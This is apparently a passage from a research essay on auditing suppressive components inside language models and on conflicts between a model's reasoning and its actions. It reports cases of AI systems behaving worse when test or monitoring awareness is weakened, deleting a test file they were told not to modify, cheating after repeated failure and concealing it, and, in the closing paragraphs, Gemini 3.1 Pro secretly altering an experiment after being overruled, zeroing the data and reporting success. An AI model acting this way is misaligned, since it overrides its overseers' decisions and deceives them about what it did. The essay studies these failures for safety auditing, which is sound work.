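Components inside a model can conflict even when their net effect is small. In Pythia 410M, the writers and cancellers nearly cancelled out on one task. An average can also mislead when it isn't close to zero. On the modular task, zeroing both groups in the same model lowered its average preference for the correct label by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. Wang explains that a small change can flip one answer while a larger change leaves another the same. An auditor should therefore remove opposing groups separately as well as together, and count how many answers change.

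Testing components one at a time can also hide an effect. In models where two core neurons carried the signal for a true-or-false verdict, Ahmad and colleagues found that slightly disturbing both neurons together changed the other components more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each alone. When they disturbed only one neuron, the other still carried part of the signal. Ordinary ablation also doesn't control how strongly a component is disturbed, so a near-zero result at one strength doesn't rule out a clear effect at another.

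A model's reasoning can contain a disagreement that its final answer doesn't show. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that in all 100 cases, DeepSeek-R1 followed an instruction to leave a concern about values out of its answer, but its reasoning raised the concern in 83 of them. A model may mention an excluded topic to keep track of what to leave out, though, so the 83 cases may not all be conflicts.

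The opposite error is to infer a hostile aim from a negative contribution. *First Token Matters* (2026) tracked typical refusal words, such as "Sorry", through the layers of reasoning models as they began responding to harmful prompts. The late layers suppressed these words and favoured openings such as "Okay", whether the model later refused or gave a harmful answer. The suppression is part of how the model begins to reason, but an auditor who examined only the harmful answers could easily have thought it caused them.

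A component's apparent meaning is also an unreliable guide to its effect on behaviour. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that strongly amplifying features for unsafe actions made the model less likely to take them, apparently because the features also represented those actions as bad.

Before testing whether a component has its own aim, an auditor should check that it contributes differently to runs that fail than to matched runs that don't.

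### From small models to frontier systems

Most of the evidence about individual suppressors comes from small open models and may not describe larger ones. Copy suppression was much weaker in Pythia 12B than in Pythia 410M, and the head-removal result on multiple-choice questions did not fully carry over between two 8-billion-parameter models. Failure rates also vary between models, and Zhang and colleagues found more misbehaviour in the smaller models of the GPT-5.4 family. Auditors can reuse the tests on a frontier system, but they shouldn't assume they will find the same heads or failure rates.

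The closest frontier equivalent to removing a suppressor is an experiment in which Anthropic weakened three directions in the activations of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The directions represent being tested, being monitored, or behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model helped users with harmful requests more often. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and the overall rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

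The model seems to misbehave less in some ways when it represents a prompt as a test. This may be because helping the user conflicts with satisfying an evaluator, or because safety training contained many test-like prompts and taught the model to be careful when it sees one. Varying the severity of the harm while weakening the directions that represent being tested would help to separate these explanations. If the cause is a conflict between goals, the effect should depend on how severe the harm is, whereas a learned response to test-like prompts could be much the same at every level.

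Frontier models can also represent an action as wrong and still take it. In one training episode, developers told Mythos Preview not to modify test files, and it deleted one that its changes had broken. A feature related to knowingly breaking rules was active at the time. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its later model, Mythos 5, also appears to know that some reckless actions are transgressive while taking them. The distilled models do something similar when they recognise a harmful request and answer it. But an active feature might only represent the situation, without opposing the action.

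The same difficulty affects the model's apparent emotions. Activity along a direction associated with desperation rose as Mythos Preview repeatedly failed at a task, then fell when the model found a way to cheat. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the direction may track the situation of having no way forward, which would explain both the signal and the cheating. Anthropic's system card reports emotion measurements for those episodes, but it uses a different set of features for the episodes in which the model concealed what it had done. Peiris proposes applying both methods to the same episodes. If the emotion signal stayed flat during concealment, an auditor who monitored only emotions would miss the concealment.

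*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory. The project lead had overruled the agent's objections to an experiment and restricted its permission to post. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of those runs, it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it replaced the key data with zeros and reported a successful run. Kimi K2.6 intervened secretly in one run, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs.

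The strong version of the goal-conflict view would predict that a component switches to another route after its objection is blocked, but here the whole model did so. The scenario also supplied the aim, since the agent read in its messages that it had already objected to the experiment. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produced failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's output raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs, so the rate is weak evidence of what happens in ordinary use.

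Lynch and colleagues also distinguish models that miss a harm from models that recognise it and proceed, because the two need different safeguards. In another scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a payment from investors without stating that this was fraud, although in a neighbouring run it identified the problem and refused. A developer with access to the model's activations could compare such runs. If a representation of fraud were equally strong in both, the developer could look for what kept recognition from leading to refusal, and suppressive components would be one candidate. If the representation were weak in the run where the model helped, the model probably missed the harm, and removing suppressive components would be unlikely to help.
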